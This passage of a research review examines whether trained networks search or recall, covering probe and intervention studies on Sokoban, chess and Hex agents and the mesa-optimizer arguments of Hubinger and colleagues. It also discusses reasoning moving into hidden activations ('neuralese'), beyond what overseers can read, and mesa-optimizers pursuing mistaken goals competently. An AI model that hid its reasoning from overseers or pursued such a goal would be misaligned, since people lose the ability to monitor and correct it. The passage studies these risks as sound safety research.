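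The activations give more direct evidence. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and which side the agent would next enter it from. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from the raw board. When the agent stood still for five steps, the plan kept improving over the 15 extra runs of the network's layers. In the 2024 study, a similar probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

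To test whether the plan guides play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits. On ordinary difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% when they counted success in any direction that didn't obviously trap the box.

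Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved during training. The agent started to benefit from idle steps at about the same time as its plans became readable. This is only a correlation, but it fits the intervention results.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism for comparing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search. A closer look at its weights changed the picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, store paths. A high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in that channel's direction. The network builds a plan as follows:

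1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each run of its layers, it extends these pieces forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can emerge.
4. Where two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

When the researchers removed the connections behind the last step, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored lowered it by 41.3%.

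This comes close to the 2024 definition of search, since the network holds competing partial plans, drops those that hit obstacles and selects one of the rest. But its evaluation of them is crude, because the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a path's length, even though training penalized the agent for every step. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer whose internal values differ harmlessly from its training reward. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other training runs, but all of these networks have a hidden state laid out like the board, which may make this kind of search unusually easy to learn.

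### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's chess network has no such loop, because it chooses each move in one forward pass through 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network without its usual tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't, because easy positions may not need look-ahead. In these puzzles, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

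The researchers changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network's run on the original. The most revealing square was the one where the third move would land. Copying its activations in a late-middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would turn a 50% probability into 13%. Among the 61 squares not directly involved, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

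One route by which this information reaches the first move is through the network's attention weights, which pass information between squares. There are about 1.5 million of these weights per position. In over 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight linking the third move's square to the first's to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe found the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

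These experiments establish look-ahead in selected, difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. But the effects depended strongly on which squares the moves shared and whether checkmate was near, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

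Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In another 23,601 puzzles of the same kind, the final output was correct. Both groups showed signs of look-ahead. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy in the failed puzzles and 90% in the solved ones.

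The network had usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe play, so Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. This recovered the correct solution in 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

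The training objective didn't call for these quiet moves. When the researchers ran the tree search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network probably failed these puzzles because it applied heuristics that work in ordinary games to rare positions. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network can't look ahead, and finding look-ahead in a network doesn't guarantee that the look-ahead determines its move.

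### Amortization in progress in Hex

AlphaZero's training is meant to turn the results of tree search into stored knowledge, and researchers can watch this happen by comparing copies of the network saved during training. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 such copies of Jones's strongest Hex agent, testing them for nine concepts that people teach to new players. One is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

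For each concept, the researchers built positions that a player can win only by using it, and trained probes to detect it in the network's activations. The full program, with tree search, began to pass the playing tests before the network alone did and before the probes improved. By the end of training, results on both the tests and the probes had levelled off. It therefore seems that the search found the concepts first and the network then learned them by learning to predict the search's choices.

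The comparison between search and network is the stronger evidence because both were tested on the same positions, whereas probes and playing tests may differ in how early they can detect an improvement. Lovering and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so they couldn't show that the concepts the probes detected guided the network's moves. At the end of training, the agent still wasted moves on dead cells, which can't affect the result, in 25% of tests. Winning doesn't require avoiding dead cells once the game is decided, so training did little to discourage these moves.

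### Written reasoning

A reasoning trace is easier to read than activations. If a model tries one approach, finds a contradiction and switches to another, the trace at least looks like a search. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent's revised plans with the self-corrections in DeepSeek's R1. But the wording alone is weak evidence of search, because distilled models can learn to write "wait" and "but" from a teacher model without learning to check their work.

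The same tests apply here. More time can help a network even when it doesn't compare alternatives, as it did when Greenblatt added a meaningless count after the question.

A tester can also stop a trace at several points and ask the model for its answer at each one. If the answer a quarter of the way through is nearly always the final one, most of the remaining text is checking or rehearsal. If the answer changes when the model abandons an approach, the model is doing some of its searching in the trace. As mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra tends to settle on an approach quickly, which may point towards rehearsal.

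A tester can check how much the answer depends on the trace by changing an intermediate result and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was relying on that step. If it stays the same, the model may have had the answer already or may have corrected the error, and the text after the edit can help show which. Even when the trace contains a search, each step may still rely on recall, just as AlphaZero's tree search relies on a network's quick estimates.

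An experiment described earlier gives indirect evidence that traces matter. Li, Zuo and colleagues let a stronger teacher model take over a student's trace, and taking over late in the trace helped far less than taking over near the start. The existing text seems to have limited even the teacher, although the teacher may also have handled long texts poorly.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

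If training only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce, the training is amortizing a search that repeated sampling could have done. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current reinforcement learning methods do this. According to the paper, the base models could already sample the trained models' reasoning paths, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but distillation could add new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

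Other results limit this claim. In Cheng and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning improved results on BoxNet even with 1,024 attempts. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, it made some correct but very rare moves common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against the claim for training that follows a curriculum.

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce nearly any solution. But if it produces a particular solution once in a million attempts on average, 1,024 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including it, so training that makes the solution common does add something for a user.

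Counting correct final answers can also overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A fair comparison requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer, or using tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add new solutions mainly on problems the base model almost never solves. On other problems, it seems to make existing solutions more frequent. In both cases, the trained model could be recalling its solutions or searching for them in its trace, so the tests above are still needed to distinguish the two.

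### Interpreting the results together

The table applies to both activations and written traces. Failing to read future steps is weak evidence on its own, because the researcher may have used the wrong probe.

| More time | Rare problems | Future steps | Effect of editing them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | Large drop | Not readable | – | Recall |
| No gain | Large drop | Readable | None | Recall, with information the network doesn't use |
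| Gain | Little or no drop | One plan, which improves | The answer follows the edit | A plan refined in steps, perhaps without comparing alternatives |
| Gain | Little or no drop | Several rival plans | Weakening one makes the network choose another | Search |
| Gain up to a limit | Good within a limited range | Rival partial plans | The network usually follows the edited plan | Search with a limited reach, as in the Sokoban agent |
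| Not applicable (single pass) | Failures where habits mislead | Readable even in some failures | Reducing a habit restores the right answer | A mixture of look-ahead and heuristics, as in Leela |
| Little gain after the early steps | Varies | The final answer is available early in the trace | Later edits have no effect and the model doesn't repair them | Recall or unwritten computation, followed by rehearsal |

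## Judging whether more computing at use makes training favour search

Tests on a finished network can show whether it searches, but not why training produced that kind of network. If developers move compute from training to use, will training produce networks that search more and rely less on stored heuristics? *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online essay about OpenAI's o1 and o3, compares this shift to a trade-off between a training algorithm and the network it trains. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described that trade-off in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

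Extra compute at use, such as sampling a hundred answers instead of one, can't change a finished network's weights. It can affect what training favours only if the extra compute is also available during training, as when reinforcement learning allows longer traces, or if developers train a later model on the results.

### Dividing the work between training and the trained network

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits. They imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. The network can also search for itself, contributing x bits in whatever situation it faces, but training must first use f(x) bits to build a network capable of that. The rest of P goes into tuning heuristics, spread over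 all N kinds. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. The search term isn't divided by N because a search can concentrate on the one situation at hand.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 10x². Both are invented for illustration.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits used to build the searcher | Tuning for each kind | Total | Total without search |
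|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 500 | 25 | 6,250 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 kinds of situation, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, it more than triples the total.

The model accounts for compute at use only in a footnote, where x has a maximum because the network has limited computing power. With 500 kinds of situation and a maximum of 5, the best total is 24.5. Raising the maximum to 25 increases the best total to 32.5, and raising it beyond 25 has no further effect. With 10 kinds, the best x is 0.5, so raising the maximum from 5 to 25 makes no difference. In this model, more compute at use therefore favours search only if tasks are varied enough that a lack of compute was limiting search.

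Cutting the training budget, by contrast, can make a network depend more on search while weakening the search itself. With 100 kinds of situation, reducing P from 10,000 to 1,000 leaves the best x at 5 but raises search's share of the total from 5% to 40%. Reducing P to 100 lowers the best x to 3.2, because there is too little training to build the stronger searcher.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and two of its assumptions matter here. Real networks reuse heuristics across situations, so N is smaller than a count of distinct problems suggests. Bits also don't grow in proportion to compute. A search that guesses blindly has to double its candidates for each further bit, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds only about 10 bits.

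### Variety of tasks and number of uses

N is easy to confuse with the number of queries, which determines how much training is worthwhile. A program that reads postcodes may process a billion envelopes a year, all posing the same task, and this heavy use justifies more training. A mathematician may ask a model 50 questions a year, no two of them alike, and this variety favours search. A general-purpose assistant is heavily used and handles very varied tasks, so there are reasons to favour both training and search.

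Variety also affects training directly, through the problems the network has to solve, while the number of queries affects it only through developers' decisions, such as how long to train or how heavily to penalize long answers. Extra training can go into heuristics or into a better searcher. In the worked example with 100 kinds of situation, all the extra training goes into heuristics once the searcher has its 250 bits.

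In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought most optimization would happen in training because developers used far more compute to train a model than to run it. Some companies now use similar amounts for each, but they divide the inference compute among a vast number of answers, so the imbalance is still enormous for any single problem. For K2-Horizon 32B, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes about one three-billionth of the pre-training compute.

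Their paper gives several other conditions that could tip the balance:

- **Compression.** Training tends to favour simple solutions. A list of every turn through one long maze may take more space than a general method for finding paths, so a searcher could emerge even from training on a single maze.
- **Reachability.** Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search algorithm that helps only once most of its parts are in place.
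- **Memory.** A network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a search.
- **Modelling people.** People plan, so a network that predicts their behaviour may acquire machinery for planning that it can also use itself.
- **Time penalties.** Penalizing computation at use encourages training to work out heuristics in advance.

Language models seem to meet the conditions on variety and modelling people, because they learn from a huge range of human writing. It is less clear that they meet the reachability condition. *The Depth Ceiling* found that networks learned to plan fewer hidden steps ahead when they received a useful signal only for getting every step right.

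In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about the limits of training. He gave about a 70% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a mesa-optimizer, if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, is too simple and inefficient for sophisticated learning, so it would have to produce a network that does such learning itself. His argument is about what advanced systems need, so it doesn't depend on how developers divide their compute.

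### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation* sorts systems by how they reach an answer. A direct optimizer compares candidate answers to the problem at hand, while an amortized one applies a mapping from problems to answers that it learned earlier. A reader's reply to the post suggests a simple way to write this down. For a problem x, the direct optimizer outputs

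argmin L(y) over all y in A,

which is the candidate with the lowest loss among those it can consider. The amortized optimizer outputs f(x), where f is the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. More compute at use enlarges A but leaves f unchanged.

Given unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the best possible answer, even one unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized optimizer only gets better at reproducing the kinds of answer its data make likely. Millidge concludes that alignment, or getting a system to do what its developers intend, is a different problem for each. Aligning a powerful direct optimizer depends almost entirely on giving it the right objective. The choice of training data also matters for an amortized optimizer, whose past behaviour is a better guide to its future behaviour. He expects AGI to be a mixture of the two, mostly amortized,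 but describes himself as highly uncertain.

Several replies dispute how much safety follows from this. One objects that almost any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, even that of a network that has learned to run a direct optimizer internally. Millidge discusses this possibility only in a postscript. Another reply points out that in reinforcement learning, more compute mostly produces more experience. If exploration reaches the harmful solutions that a direct optimizer would find, an amortized agent can learn them too. Distillation carries the same risk because it can remove a search while keeping what it found.

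A third reply suggests comparing the two kinds of optimization using the same objective. A reward model, trained to predict people's ratings, can choose the best of many answers at use, or it can provide the scores for reinforcement learning so that one answer is enough. Both methods exploit the reward model's errors if developers optimize too hard, but earlier research found that the damage grows along a differently shaped curve for each. Safety results for one method therefore may not carry over to the other.

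### Search in outside code

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search, like AlphaZero's tree search, reduces the benefit of the network learning its own search. The argument is strongest when the hard-coded search compares the options both in training and in use. People can then read the search procedure and replace the rule that scores its results, although a learned scoring rule can still be wrong.

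But AlphaZero's training also encourages search within the network, because it rewards the network for predicting what the tree search will choose, and looking ahead within its layers can improve that prediction. Leela's network, which was trained this way, does look ahead in some difficult positions. Tree search may therefore reduce the need for internal search during play, while training the network to imitate its results.

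Repeated sampling does not push training towards search within the network if developers add it only after training. If they train the model to do well over many attempts, it may become better at proposing varied candidates, while the verifier still selects among them. Moving compute from training to use in this way could make the whole system search more without any increase in search within the network.

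### Search in written text

Reinforcement learning with long traces gives a model the time and memory to write down an approach, check it, reject it and try another. Each of these steps may help a little on its own, so training can build up a full search through small improvements. Ord describes the benefit of longer traces as more time to solve a problem rather than more intelligence.

The limit on each forward pass hardly changes. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call this limit opaque serial depth and measure it by counting the simple operations, each on one or two numbers, that must happen in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of 10, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

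For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Making the text a hundred times longer adds only about 133 steps to the depth, or 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth can't solve some planning problems, however many operations they do in parallel. Long plans should therefore have to pass through the text. The result concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't rule out short plans like those in Leela's network.

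Redwood Research finds that this depth has grown slowly in open models, none of which exceeds 17,000 by its measure, while developers have relied on longer written reasoning. If training has shifted towards search since the first reasoning models, most of that shift has probably happened in the written reasoning.

Long traces don't always contain good search, though. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate, and identified five ways this happens. A written search may also take its goal from the user's request, in which case changing the prompt changes the goal. That is less worrying than a fixed internal objective that training put into the weights.

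### Search in activations

Millidge first made his argument in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), before long reasoning traces were a standard part of training. In his later version, he distinguishes search within one forward pass from search across several. He thought powerful search within one pass would be difficult because networks had a fixed number of layers and no recurrence. Someone objected in a reply that nobody knows enough about what search requires to be confident of this.

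Recurrent depth weakens his reason. Redwood Research estimates that just doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Other designs pass hidden states, instead of written tokens, from one reasoning step to the next. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 such steps would have a depth of more than 11 million.

It isn't always obvious which steps count as hidden. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a passage by revising it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can.

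This question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Other coverage identified the technique as recurrent depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable.

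The chief scientist also said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research points out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Such an increase would fit Astra's large gain on mathematics problems solved without a reasoning trace. However, better heuristics or a better pre-trained model could also produce that gain, and nobody has shown that Astra compares rival plans in its activations.

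### The pressure to shorten and distil

Developers who pay for every token have good reason to train models to replace search with heuristics. One way to do this is to add a length penalty in reinforcement learning, which is a time penalty of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

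Search is also inefficient without good heuristics to guide it. Suppose only one in 2⁶⁰ possible plans would work. Comparing a million candidates supplies about 20 of the 60 bits needed to find it, so whatever proposes the candidates has to supply the other 40. Stored knowledge may therefore supply most of the information even in a system that searches, and training will keep improving that knowledge.

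In a reply to the essay on inference scaling, Gwern argues that much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Once o1 finds a correct answer, developers can delete the dead ends from its trace and train the next model on what remains. The final model would then usually need little search, just as AlphaZero's successors can play well after looking only a few moves ahead. Forethought also distinguishes between inference compute used in training and in deployment. A developer could greatly increase inference compute during training while customers see only fast models that have already learned much of what search would find.

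The kind of thinking developers train depends on what they keep in the traces. A successor trained on traces without dead ends learns to go straight to a good approach. Keeping the mistakes and corrections also teaches it how to recover when its first approach fails. Shortening the traces may replace a written search with a heuristic, or it may move some of the search into the activations, where it is harder to see.

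### Why a shift would matter

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a network that searches competently for the wrong thing. They describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to reach doors or to reach red objects, and either goal would earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the second goal would plan efficient routes to the red objects instead of the doors. An agent that had only memorised turns would more likely wander or get stuck.

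The contrast is less sharp in practice. As someone noted in reply to Millidge, an agent without internal search can also appear to pursue a mistaken goal competently, because training selected heuristics that usually led to it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search leads to coherent goals, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. The Sokoban agent, with its harmless departure from the training reward, is a mild example.

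Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a double-edged sword because penalizing time at use could also make a mistaken goal more likely in the networks that still search. Suppose a network has time for 100 units of work. Judging a plan by the true objective takes 10 units, and judging it by a rough substitute takes one. The network can compare 10 plans by the true objective or 100 by the substitute, and it scores better with the substitute if the substitute is accurate enough on the training problems. With time for only 10 units, the network can judge just one plan by the true objective, so it can't search that way, but it can still compare 10 plans by the substitute.

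### Evidence that would support or count against a shift

| Observation | What it would suggest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A network improves with extra time and chooses among rival plans | Training can produce search in activations | Yes, in the Sokoban agent |
| Networks given more iterations in training compare more plans | A shift towards search in activations | No direct test |
| More varied tasks produce more search for the same training compute | Hubinger and colleagues' model is right about variety | No direct test |
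| Models trained with longer traces more often reject an approach and find a better one | A shift towards search in text | Mixed: self-correction is common in traces, but GPT-6 Astra tends to choose its approach early |
| Newer models solve harder problems without a trace | More work in activations, by search or by heuristics | Yes, most clearly in GPT-6 Astra |
| Models keep their accuracy after training removes the trace | Amortization can replace written steps | Mixed: nearly complete for nine-digit multiplication, much less for word problems |
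| Editing one stored goal redirects a model's plans in new situations | A mesa-optimizer with a coherent goal | Not shown in language models |

One experiment could combine the two missing tests. A researcher could train Sokoban agents that run their layers one, three or nine times per move, on sets of 100, 10,000 and a million levels, then look for rival plans in their activations. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the number of runs per move should make little difference with 100 levels, which an agent can memorise, and a much bigger difference with a million. Agents that run their layers more often also use more compute for each training game, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with equal training compute. If the agents with nine runs per move solved more levels but compared no more plans, the extra compute would have improved their heuristics instead.

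A similar experiment with language models could train copies of one base model on the same reinforcement learning problems, each with a different token limit. Testing all the copies with the same limit afterwards would separate what training had changed from the benefit of being allowed more tokens.
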